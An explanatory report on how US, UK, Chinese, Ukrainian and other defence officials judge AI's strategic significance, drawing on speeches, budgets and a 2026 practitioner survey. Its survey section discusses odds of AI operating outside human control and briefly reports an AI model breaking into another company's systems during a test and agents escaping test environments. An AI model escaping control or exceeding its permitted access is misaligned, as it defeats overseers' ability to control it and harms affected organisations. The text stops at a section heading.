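# How defence and security officials assess the strategic significance of AI

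## What does it mean to call AI strategically significant?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of computers for tasks that take intelligence when people do them, such as recognising an object in a photograph or planning a route. Armed forces and intelligence services in many countries now use it, and the people who run them disagree about how much it matters. Some see AI as a useful aid to their existing forces. Others expect it to revolutionise how states fight, and some expect it to act independently or to determine which state dominates the rest.

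Outsiders find the disagreement hard to follow, partly because officials use the word "strategic" loosely. It means little more than "important" in ordinary speech but has a narrower sense in military usage, so what an official is claiming depends on which sense they mean.

### The levels of war

Military writers divide war into three levels. The tactical level is a single engagement between opposing units. The operational level is the campaign, a series of engagements that a commander plans to achieve a larger military aim, such as taking a region. The strategic level is the use or threat of campaigns for political ends.

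AI could matter at the tactical, operational or strategic level. A drone with onboard image recognition can keep flying at a vehicle after jamming cuts the link to its pilot, which is a tactical effect. Software that combines satellite images, radio intercepts and supply records from across a theatre, and proposes which bridges and depots to strike over the coming month, works at the operational level. Finding ships could have a strategic effect. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of national security practitioners, cites Chinese military procurement documents that show a sustained interest in detecting US naval and space assets. Suppose AI let China locate every American aircraft carrier in the western Pacific at any hour. Even without any fighting, a US president might then hesitate to promise Taiwan help, and Taiwan's government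 might bargain differently with Beijing.

Strategic significance is how far something changes which states can achieve their political aims by force or by threatening it. Something is tactically significant if it changes how well a unit fights, but fighting well does not guarantee that a state achieves its aims. American forces won most of their large battles in Vietnam, and the United States still lost the war. A drone that doubles a platoon's hits is tactically significant on its first day, but it may have no strategic significance if the enemy has the same drone by the following spring.

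Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, observes that much writing on military AI stays at the tactical level or turns to the ethics of autonomous weapons. The strategic effects Black considers include a shift in the balance between attack and defence, a faster spread of weapons, and more power for non-state groups. AI that was never used in weapons could also be strategically significant if it made one country's economy grow much faster than its rivals'. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, points out that no country keeps military superiority for long without the economy to pay for it.

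Officers also distinguish the nature of war from its character. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022) contains a short version of the distinction. War, on the ministry's account, is violent, competitive, chaotic and fundamentally political, and none of that changes. Warfare, meaning the conduct of war mainly by military means, has a character that does change, along with technology, economies, societies and cultures. Other statements of the doctrine add uncertainty and the human will to the list of constants. (Usage is not strict even at the top. In the foreword to the same document Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, then the head of the British armed forces, writes that the nature of *warfare* has not changed.)

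A general who says that AI is changing the character of war is describing an effect that, under military doctrine, any major technology would be expected to have. The claim that AI changes the nature of war is much stronger. It would mean, for instance, that people no longer decided whom to fight or when to stop, so that war was no longer a human and political activity.

A change in only the character of war can still be large. The machine gun changed war's character, and Horowitz notes that it helped to create the trench stalemate of the First World War once both sides had it and combined it with barbed wire. The doctrine also isn't evidence against the stronger claim that AI changes war's nature, because it starts from the premise that war's nature is constant.

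### What officials mean by "AI"

The term "AI" covers a wide range of systems. In 2018 Horowitz described three military uses. AI can steer machines, such as a swarm of drones. It can interpret information, as in Project Maven, a US programme to automate the analysis of drone video. It can also support command by analysing large data sets and making forecasts that guide a commander's decisions. This third use includes targeting and planning software. Soldiers call most of this software decision support, meaning software that gathers information, sorts it or makes recommendations, while a person makes the decision.

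Newer systems fit this scheme less neatly. Language models write, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject, and AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, a June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the US defence department to speed up the supply of frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time) to troops and intelligence analysts.

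Two officials discussing "AI" can each find the other unreasonable because they have different systems in mind. An admiral may be thinking of an image recogniser that only labels tanks and whose error rate testers can measure, while an intelligence chief is thinking of an agent working on a computer network, which may take steps that nobody listed in advance.

Drones are another source of confusion, because many of them contain no AI. Under Horowitz's definition, a remotely controlled robot does not count as AI, however advanced it is. He also distinguishes automatic devices, such as an explosive on a tripwire, from automated ones, which run through several steps that a programmer set in advance, and from autonomous ones, which have some latitude in how they reach a goal. Much of the drone footage from recent wars shows drones that pilots are flying by video link, so an official who treats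 it as proof of what AI can do is mistaking the pilots' work for AI's.

Two further terms describe an AI system's level of ability, whatever its use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at about human level across all domains, and superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI well above that level. There is no agreed test for either. Horowitz placed systems on a continuum from narrow AI, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to a superintelligent general system. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the leading AI developers use several definitions of superintelligence, though the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Perhaps for this reason, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked their respondents about "AGI-like" and "ASI-like" systems.

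American usage has been even harder to interpret since the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence", or SI, the US executive branch's name for all AI. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), agencies must use the new name in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, but existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old one.

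The order did not change what the law covers. "Super Intelligence" keeps the statutory definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. Both a frontier model and a program that forecasts demand for spare parts meet that definition. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition.

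The name "Super Intelligence" was already in use for something else, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* the week before the signing. An American official who now speaks of deploying Super Intelligence may mean a routine system, such as one that sorts invoices. Spelling helps somewhat, because the technology industry typically writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the administration writes it as two words with capitals.

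Not everyone in Washington has switched from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" ("SI"). Giella found a State Department page that describes an initiative as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models at or near real superintelligence.

### Four questions inside one

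Even officials who mean the same systems can talk past each other, because "how much does AI matter?" runs together four questions.

Calling AI strategically significant can be a claim about the size of its effects. AI might improve results at the margin, or it might overturn the ranking of military powers. An official can expect very large tactical effects and small strategic ones without contradiction. Any estimate of size also depends on an estimate of adoption, the work of turning an available technology into something that forces use at scale. Horowitz draws on decades of research to argue that the choices governments and organisations make about a technology affect world politics much more than the technology itself. On that view, two officials who watched the same test can still expect different effects if one has less confidence in the procurement office.

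The timing of AI advances matters a great deal to defence planners, who buy ships and aircraft that will serve for thirty years or more. Horowitz expected narrow AI to account for most of the military effect over the following two decades, and said experts could not agree whether AI beyond human abilities was fairly near or hundreds of years away. He cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected a system capable of writing a best-selling book by 2049. Less than eight years later, the US Congress was drafting orders for the Pentagon to study AGI.

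Calling AI strategically significant also leaves open who gains from it. Horowitz sets out two possibilities. In the first, commercial companies drive progress and military algorithms resemble civilian ones, so the technology spreads quickly, the gap between the leading powers and the rest narrows, and being first brings little advantage. In the second, the leaders pull further ahead, either because the most important military uses come out of defence laboratories and are harder for rivals to copy, or because the cost of computing shuts out all but the richest countries. A minister in a small state and a planner in Washington could therefore agree that AI will have enormous effects but disagree about whether the small state will benefit.

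The last question is whether AI is the same kind of thing as earlier military technology. Horowitz calls it an enabler, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, which economists would call a general-purpose technology. In their foreword to the 2026 survey, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, head of the institute that ran it, highlight a recommendation from respondents to treat AI as a strategic environment and not merely as a tool to acquire. Others go further and describe AI as an actor. An official's answer tends to affect their answers to the other three questions, because it determines which past cases seem worth consulting.

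Two generals could agree about how AI will change military power and still give a parliamentary defence committee conflicting advice, because they disagree about when. Both might believe that AI will eventually reorder military power, that the richest states will gain most, and that AI, like an engine, goes inside other equipment. The first expects the change within five years, and asks the committee to cancel an order for tanks and spend the money on drones and computing. The second expects it in twenty-five years, and tells the committee that AI is immature and the tanks must come first. Newspapers would describe them as an enthusiast and a sceptic, though the second could make the first's recommendation if he expected the change twenty years sooner.

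Officials can also use the same words to mean different things. Two ministers may both say that AI will transform warfare, when one is thinking of cheaper maintenance by 2040 and the other fears that a rival will soon gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can resist it or catch up.

### The officials and why their beliefs matter

The officials who assess AI's strategic significance include ministers, who decide what a country buys and whether it fights, and commanders, who choose what their units train for. Intelligence chiefs tell both groups how far rivals have got. Civilian planners, who are less visible, write the requirements and scenarios that shape budgets. The group has widened as governments have come to see AI as more than a military matter. When Trump announced an AI task force in October 2026, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in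 charge. Its other members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

Legislators on defence committees also belong on the list, at least in countries where they write binding instructions. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described one such instruction, a provision in the annual US defence policy bill that would require senior Pentagon leaders to examine the military implications of AGI. The bill became law that December. The committee must be in place by 1 April 2026, meet every quarter, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to the legislation database AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The Pentagon now has to spend senior officers' time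 on a question that many defence planners could leave to researchers when Horowitz wrote.

Beliefs affect doctrine in the same way. The memorandum of June 2026 also required the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which was more than a decade old. An administration that thought AI was only marginally useful would have had little reason to revise the policy.

The effect on rivals is harder to trace and possibly more dangerous. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues base their argument on Robert Jervis, a political scientist who held in 1976 that many conflicts arise from how leaders perceive their situation rather than from the situation itself. A government that sees a neighbour's arms build-up as aggression may feel justified in taking a hard line, but it will respond quite differently if it sees the build-up as a sign of insecurity. AI is easier to misread than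 most weapons because satellites can count missile silos but cannot photograph what a model can do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect leaders to err in both directions at once, treating AI as a war-winning weapon in one domain while dismissing its relevance in another.

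## What do senior officials say about AI, and how far apart are they?

In public, senior officials mostly agree that AI will change war a great deal. They disagree about who will gain from it and how much their own forces actually use it. Hardly any treat AI as something that acts in its own right.

### The largest claims in Washington

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sent senior Pentagon leaders and commanders a six-page memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. Hegseth writes that AI "will re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". This is a big claim, although in military doctrine it concerns only war's character and not its nature.

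Hegseth calls the change a race and concludes that "speed wins". He tells his staff to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word and may mean something looser, but either way he is willing to field systems that still have faults.

That judgment depends on whether there is a race in which the first force to adopt AI gains a lead that others can't close. If there is, a year's delay could lose a war, which is worse than losing a mission to a faulty system. If the technology instead spreads quickly and being first brings little lasting benefit, one of the two possibilities Horowitz described in 2018, the case for tolerating faults is much weaker. Hegseth asserts that there is a race but doesn't argue for it.

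His orders require suppliers to be able to deliver their newest models to the forces within 30 days of public release. A board meets every month to remove barriers and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. Seven "pace-setting projects" are meant to show the rest of the department how fast it should move. In one, Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies test ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. A third gives about three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models.

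Hegseth expects the United States to benefit most from AI, citing its computing, models, capital markets, and operational data from two decades of combat, which he says no other military can replicate. He treats AI as a tool, a "disruptive technology" for making the force more lethal, but he wants the organisation rebuilt around it. He asks staff to imagine how they would have designed each process if today's AI had existed at the time. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, October 2026) describes his plan for a new command with a component in each service.

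Orders like these are better evidence of intention than a speech, because subordinates have to act on them. They are weaker evidence of what Hegseth privately expects, because he was writing to a bureaucracy he considers slow and had good reason to make the matter sound urgent.

Paul Lyons, the principal deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy, went further in May. He told a breakfast meeting in Washington that frontier models meant "not evolutionary warfare, but revolutionary warfare", according to CyberScoop's *Pentagon cyber official calls advanced AI ‘revolutionary warfare’*. He was referring to models such as Mythos, developed by the American company Anthropic, which is unusually good at hacking. Such a model matters wherever armed forces depend on networks, power and water. Its effect on artillery combat is less clear, though Lyons spoke of warfare in general.

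Defence analysts use "revolution in military affairs" to mean a large increase in effectiveness that comes from new technology together with new organisation and doctrine. By that standard, Lyons was describing only the new technology. He said the Pentagon was still working out what legal authorities it needed and how to use such models in its decisions.

Lyons also said that the United States had a strategic advantage because American companies lead in frontier AI. MeriTalk, which covered the same breakfast, reported that White House officials were more guarded. Nick Polk, who runs federal cybersecurity at the White House budget office, warned that adversaries could eventually use similar models and pointed out that attackers still have to get into a network before they can do anything.

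Lyons's superior, Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, had also stressed the danger when she testified sixteen days earlier. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026) records her calling AI "a powerful force multiplier" for attackers that had lowered the barrier to advanced cyber operations and blurred the line between states and other groups. A force multiplier makes an existing force more effective, which is a much smaller change than a revolution. The same office therefore described AI both as a revolution that America was leading and as a multiplier that helps weaker attackers. Both accounts supported the same policy, since Sutton and Lyons each went on to argue that cyber defence alone wasn't enough.

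### Two chiefs of defence

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior American officer, addressed an air force conference on 16 September 2026. His general theme, according to *US military must adapt as formations will be ‘hunted’ by autonomous systems* (Stassis, 2026), was that AI and autonomous systems are changing the character of war, which few officers would dispute.

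Harper (2026), in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, reports that Caine named advances in AI and cyber capabilities as the top factor speeding up change in warfare. He advised commanders to assume that autonomous systems will hunt their formations, that jamming will cover the whole radio spectrum and that the enemy will track them in real time. He said the advantage will go to the side that sees, understands, decides and acts first.

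Caine's main example was the small attack drone in Ukraine, which now sometimes carries image recognition to counter jamming. He added that a newly arrived Russian recruit may survive only 20 to 30 minutes in certain parts of the front. Caine blamed those deaths on cheap precision weapons in general. A listener could easily have blamed them on AI, though human pilots still fly most of the drones in that war.

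Caine said that cheap precision also helps small units, so it presumably helps small armies too. He asked for a "high-low mix" of cheap and costly systems, rather than concluding that the United States should give up its expensive ships and aircraft.

Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the British armed forces, told an audience of engineers, investors and company founders in June that he expects AI to have a "truly transformative" effect on defence, at least as large as the internet's (Knighton, 2026, *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*). Like Hegseth, he treats adoption as decisive, saying that whichever side takes up technology faster "will win".

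Knighton is much less sure than Hegseth about where the technology is going. He admits to being "perhaps swayed by the AI doomsters" and to secretly hoping that progress will turn out to have limits. He argues that defence should adopt the existing models anyway, because they could transform warfare even if progress stopped now. This avoids the dispute about timing, but it depends on present-day tools being good enough, and the British evidence he offers for that is thin. Under Project Asgard, the army is using AI agents and language models in Estonia to speed up soldiers' decisions. The navy is testing autonomous navigation on an experimental ship. Knighton himself says that uses like these "remain small scale and to some extent experimental".

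The speech also launched a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force, or Task Force RAID, which reports directly to him. It can recruit outside the standard process, and can sign contracts without passing through several layers of approval. Knighton gave it four problems:

- combining intelligence from many sources
- building a picture of who is transmitting and jamming across the electromagnetic spectrum
- automating operational planning, beginning with AI agents at the headquarters that runs British operations overseas
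- making swarms of AI-controlled drones work

He told the engineers that most of these probably didn't sound difficult, but that Britain wasn't doing them "despite knowing that the technology exists". He also recalled a delegate at a London conference in April who complained that, for the fourth year running, speakers were calling for urgent action.

Those admissions are the most credible part of the speech because they don't flatter the organisation Knighton leads. His optimism about who will gain from AI deserves more caution. He believes that free societies, with their universities and capital markets, will out-innovate authoritarian rivals, but he also expects those rivals to use AI in ways that British law and ethics forbid. He doesn't explain why the advantage in innovation should outweigh the advantage of fewer restrictions, though he does want the West to control access to its best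 models.

### Admiral Bradley's "reality check"

The most reserved of the prominent American statements came from Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, at a conference in Tampa in May 2026. He said AI was making his forces more efficient in many ways, but that "very few, if any" of the systems on the battlefield were using "true AI at the edge". The edge is the front line, where a drone or a soldier's device has to work without a reliable link to a distant data centre. Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) has the fullest account of the remarks.

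Bradley didn't say what would count as true AI. Four months later Caine described Ukrainian battlefield drones with AI-enabled vision, which appears to contradict Bradley. Perhaps Bradley didn't count narrow image recognition as true AI, or thought such drones too rare to matter among the thousands both sides launch each day. Neither man was talking about software at headquarters, where the US uses AI much more.

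Bradley also said that AI would change how his forces use their tools, but "no more so than" the steps that led from the sling to the bow, the machine gun and the Tomahawk cruise missile. This comparison still allows for enormous effects, like those the machine gun had on the First World War. But Bradley rejected the idea that AI is a different kind of thing. In his view, a person still decides to use violence and has to be confident about where it will land, because machines "can't be held accountable".

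Task & Purpose reported that Bradley was answering a question at the end of a wide-ranging panel about using AI to find targets, which the moderator had called a "holy grail". Toropin (2026), in *Special operations commander says while AI could determine targets*, reports that Bradley can imagine AI determining what to hit, provided that people can trust it. His colleagues at the conference talked mostly about paperwork. The command's senior enlisted soldier hoped that AI would take over administrative tasks, and its head of procurement wanted relief from "mundane tasks". Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told Toropin that it was true to picture military AI both as an office assistant and as an aid to targeting.

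Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave a very different speech at the same conference. He described a transformation that was in its early stages and was compressing years of progress into months, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Asymmetric Edge*.

In written testimony three weeks earlier, excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *SOF at the Edge* (2026), Bradley also called sustained investment in AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems critical to his command's edge. He told senators at the same hearing that "the most decisive advantage we have" was people. He had an institutional reason to say this, since his force depends on a few highly trained people. But he urged care in public while his own minister was demanding speed, so his caution probably reflects a real judgment.

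### China's doctrine and its officers' doubts

Chinese military theory gives AI a larger place than American or British doctrine does. It divides modern warfare into stages. Mechanised warfare depends on engines and firepower, while "informatised" warfare depends on networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The next stage is "intelligentised" warfare (*zhinenghua*, roughly "making intelligent"), in which AI interprets sensor data, helps commanders make decisions, and controls uncrewed systems. The government's 2019 white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, described this stage as approaching. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress in October 2022 that China should develop uncrewed and intelligent combat capabilities faster.

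A theory of stages makes a stronger claim than Caine's remark about character. If intelligentised warfare is the next stage, every serious army has to reach it, and an army that stays behind is obsolete however well it performs the old tasks. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some Chinese strategists saw this shift as a chance to leap ahead of the United States, which has so much invested in the older way of fighting. Some also anticipated a "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow. That idea comes closer to a claim about the nature of war than anything Hegseth or Caine has said.

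Chinese officers have been frank about their military's weaknesses. For about a decade the military press has complained of the "five incapables": officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army officer, collected many such passages in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019) and argued that outsiders should take them seriously because the writers were addressing one another. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by Chinese defence experts, who saw technical obstacles to using AI in war, including poor military data and inadequate networks.

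Self-criticism in a party newspaper can justify a training reform or a bigger research budget, as testimony to Congress can, but these complaints resemble Knighton's. In both countries, leaders describe a transformed battlefield, while people closer to the work say the data is unusable.

### Ukraine and other states

Danylo Tsvok heads the AI research centre that Ukraine's defence ministry founded in March 2026. He told Reuters in June that AI was already forming "a new paradigm of warfare". According to KiprInform's *Ukraine says AI is reshaping warfare and could define battlefield advantage* (2026), which carried his remarks, Ukraine uses AI to fly drones at targets, help plan operations and process data on Russian missile attacks. Tsvok expects separate systems to merge into one network that oversees the battlefield. He thinks that if the war goes on, the next three to five years could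 bring a "war of operating systems", in which the side that has more data and understands it better has the advantage.

His forecast is more precise than most and can be checked against later events. He also has closer experience of the fighting than any of the Americans or Britons. But he runs a new centre under a minister who wants AI to be central to Ukraine's defence strategy, and Ukraine needs foreign backers to believe it has something to teach.

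Vladimir Putin made the best-known Russian statement in 2017, when he told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Taken literally, he was claiming that AI gives the leader a decisive advantage, and no official quoted from 2026 has gone so far. When Sébastien Lecornu, then France's armed forces minister, presented a new defence AI agency in 2024, he described the choice as getting in early or falling behind. Israel's defence ministry opened an administration for AI and autonomy in January 2025. That March, NATO bought an AI-enabled command system from the American company Palantir about six months after setting out what it needed, which is very fast for the alliance.

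### Comparing the positions

| Official | Size of effect | Timing | Who gains | Kind of thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons | Revolutionary | Under way | The US, through its companies | Tool, above all for cyber operations |
| Hegseth | Redefines military affairs | Within a decade | The US, if it moves fast | Tool that requires a rebuilt organisation |
| Tsvok | New paradigm | Under way; single networks soon | The side with better data | Network that oversees the battle |
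| Knighton | Transformative | Possible with today's models | The faster adopter | Tool for commanders and engineers |
| Caine | Changes war's character | Under way | The side that acts first | Tool |
| Sutton | Multiplies cyber threats | Under way | Attackers, including weaker ones | Tool |
| Bradley | Comparable to earlier weapons | Little at the edge so far | Not stated | Tool under human control |

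The officials agree most about what kind of thing AI is. The network Tsvok describes is the closest to an exception, but even he says that it proposes solutions. They disagree most about who gains from AI, and their answers tend to reflect their jobs. Sutton, for instance, whose office has to worry about intruders, thinks about how an intruder could use AI.

Hegseth and Knighton both believe that speed decides the outcome. If new models appear every few months, a force that leads by adopting the latest one has to win its lead again each time. That is a reason to hurry, but although neither official draws this conclusion, it also implies a long contest between forces that stay fairly close, in which no state need ever gain a decisive advantage.

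None of the seven officials says much about strategic significance in the strict sense. They talk about finding targets, planning operations and getting into networks. Knighton wants to deter adversaries, and one of Hegseth's seven projects concerns deterrence, but neither explains what a state with better AI could make another state do, or how fighting better would give it that influence.

Officials also speak to influence their audiences. Knighton ended by asking the technologists he was addressing for help. In a memorandum that Beijing can read, Hegseth announces American dominance and tells talented engineers that the Pentagon is a good place to work. Expressing worry helps officials win funds, and Sutton told senators that adversaries were using AI "to outcompete us". A government can sensibly tell its rivals that it is ahead and its legislature that it is in danger of falling behind,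 so neither message is a reliable forecast.

### Words and money

Budgets offer a rough check on what officials say, because programmes compete for the same money. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) totals $1,450 billion for the year that began in October 2026. It includes $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Together these come to $74.2 billion, which is about 5 per cent of the total and slightly more than the $71.4 billion for nuclear forces.

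The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion, about 7 per cent of the Pentagon's request, for a broader category called "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The two figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The category covers government-owned computing centres for AI, $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified, and an extra $500 million for Hegseth's pace-setting projects, about 0.03 per cent of the request.

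Neither percentage measures the share of spending that goes to AI. The drone money pays for airframes, motors and anti-drone guns, and people on the ground will fly many of the aircraft. AI that sorts intelligence or schedules maintenance can be funded under budget lines with different names.

Congress may never approve much of this money. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service (2026) list drones and AI among the priorities for which the Pentagon sought "mandatory" funds, which come outside the normal annual appropriations. The administration wanted Congress to pass $350 billion of these funds in a separate bill. On 23 November Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said that Congress had run out of time to do so and that the total would probably end up nearer $1 trillion (reported by Beinart (2026) in *Coons*).

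*Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its own bill, lists $6.2 billion under the heading for drones and counter-drone systems. That is about 0.6 per cent of nearly $1.1 trillion.

In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the senators complain that the Pentagon buys innovative technology too slowly and has been slow to learn from modern battlefields. They object to one-off money, which they think cannot sustain a programme, so the roughly tenfold gap in funding doesn't show that they believe in autonomy that much less than Hegseth does. The Pentagon's acting comptroller had described the mandatory request in April as "kind of a one-time plus up", in a briefing that the Congressional Research Service quotes. The same request included munitions and critical minerals, so its use for AI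 doesn't show that the administration thought AI expendable.

Officials can also think very highly of AI and still give it a small share of the budget. Software costs much less than a submarine, and private companies pay for most of the development of frontier models, which Hegseth assumes in his memorandum will continue. Governments also still have to pay for ships and missiles that their predecessors ordered, whatever the current minister thinks of them. Budget shares are better evidence of what an organisation has managed to turn into programmes than of what its leaders expect.

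Official statements about AI and actual spending differ most clearly on software. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that the White House twice ordered faster adoption of AI in early June, then sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request on 24 June with no dedicated money for AI software. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail. Commands buy most such software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and the war with Iran had drained those accounts, so even a commander who fully agreed with the January strategy might have had to choose between a planning tool and flying hours. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI-enabled planning tools to American commands, and he discloses that the company would profit from the spending he recommends.

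## What do surveys of officers and officials find?

Officials are under less pressure to persuade an audience in a confidential questionnaire than in a speech or a funding request. Researchers have given such questionnaires to American security practitioners, officers on staff courses and cadets. Most respondents expect AI to be useful and want humans to keep control of it, but they are much less sure how it will affect conflict between states.

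### What American practitioners expect

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the broadest survey in September 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute invited 350 people, and 111 completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July. It had more than 70 questions, and each respondent received $150 for completing it. Of the 111, 87 per cent were serving or former US government staff, with a median of ten years in government. Nearly half of these staff had worked at the Pentagon and about a third in the president's executive office.

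Respondents' median best guess for the arrival of human-level, "AGI-like" systems was 2032, and 80 per cent expected them by 2035. Their median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty said it would never arrive.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the dates are close to those of professional forecasters. This similarity is weaker support for the dates than it seems, because people who work on AI policy read published forecasts and may be repeating them.

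Respondents also estimated the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Answers clustered towards both ends, so few respondents can have put the chance at about one in three.

Some respondents may have had different events in mind. Someone who counts an AI agent briefly escaping from a test environment would give a higher number than someone thinking of a permanent loss of control. The answers about catastrophe suggest that many respondents expect losses of control that stop well short of disaster. Only 26 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent.

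The survey's own organisers have overstated these results. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), a digest of the launch event, Tkeshelashvili calls respondents "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but at least half of them put the chance at 33 per cent or less. Shanahan and Reiner write in the foreword that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is about 34 of the 111 respondents, or 61 per cent of the 56 who gave a definite answer to both questions. About a quarter of respondents said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

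The forecasts are also rough because long experience in government doesn't make someone a practised forecaster. Respondents gave an early, a central and a late estimate for each date, and 17 of them put the three in an impossible order, for instance with the early date after the central one. The researchers kept these people's central estimates and dropped their early and late ones.

Written comments ranged from the government's lack of technical expertise to the idea of AI as a strategic environment. Several respondents rejected AGI as a frame for policy. One wrote that work on military capabilities could go ahead regardless of how likely people thought AGI was, and others suspected companies of bending the definition to attract investment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this group a vocal minority but don't give its size. The group matters because an official who finds the concept useless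 may still enter a date on the survey form, and that date is then included in the median.

### Confident about the forces, unsure about conflict

Only 2 per cent of respondents saw no significant opportunity for AI to make the US military more effective. The uses they chose most often were cyber defence (73 per cent) and intelligence analysis (61 per cent).

The institute also asked how AI would reshape conflict, and here no answer came close to a majority:

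- 32 per cent were unsure
- 23 per cent expected new conflict between great powers
- 19 per cent expected more frequent regional conflicts
- 15 per cent expected no significant change

So almost everyone thought AI would help the armed forces, but only 42 per cent chose one of the two specific changes in conflict.

Respondents were more willing to take a position on relations with China. Fifty-four per cent said AI would raise the risk of escalation between the two countries, while 7 per cent said it would lower it. Their leading military worry, which 62 per cent placed in their top three, was that AI would speed up operational decisions until human commanders couldn't keep up. Some Chinese strategists had anticipated this years earlier and called it "singularity".

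Most of the group did not share Hegseth's view that moving too slowly on AI development is a greater risk than neglecting safety. When asked about the trade-off, 38 per cent wanted a balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety or strongly preferred it, and 29 per cent favoured speed. Only 2 per cent strongly preferred speed. Nearly all, 96 per cent, said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Far fewer, 56 per cent, supported a ban on lethal systems that act without human authorisation. Campaigners often treat such a ban as the minimum, but a large minority of this rather cautious group did not endorse it.

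### Who answered, and who paid

The institute recruited respondents through professional networks and then through referrals from participants. This is a convenience sample, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all American officials holds a view. More than 93 per cent of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 per cent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. More of them named technology or technology policy as their field (55 per cent) than defence and weapons (35 per cent). Officers who think AI is a fad were probably not in those networks, and any who were would have had little reason to spend 40 minutes taking part.

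Shanahan and Reiner say the sample size was designed to avoid too much bias in either direction, but sample size can't prevent bias. If people who think AI is unimportant don't answer, a larger sample only estimates the views of the others more precisely. According to the foreword, every finding "assumes" AI has the potential to be extraordinarily powerful. The survey is therefore a poor test of whether officials think AI matters, but a fair guide to what worries those who already think it does.

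The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, supported the survey. In October 2025 it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and some results are awkward for the funder, such as the low estimates of extinction risk and the lack of a majority for putting safety first. It is more plausible that the funder influenced the choice of questions. Few defence ministries would think to ask their staff what probability of global catastrophe society should accept in return for leadership in AI, and the answer to such a question makes headlines.

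The questionnaire went out just after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared and closed shortly before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. If asked in August, the same people might have given higher estimates of the risk of losing control of AI.

### What makes officers trust a system

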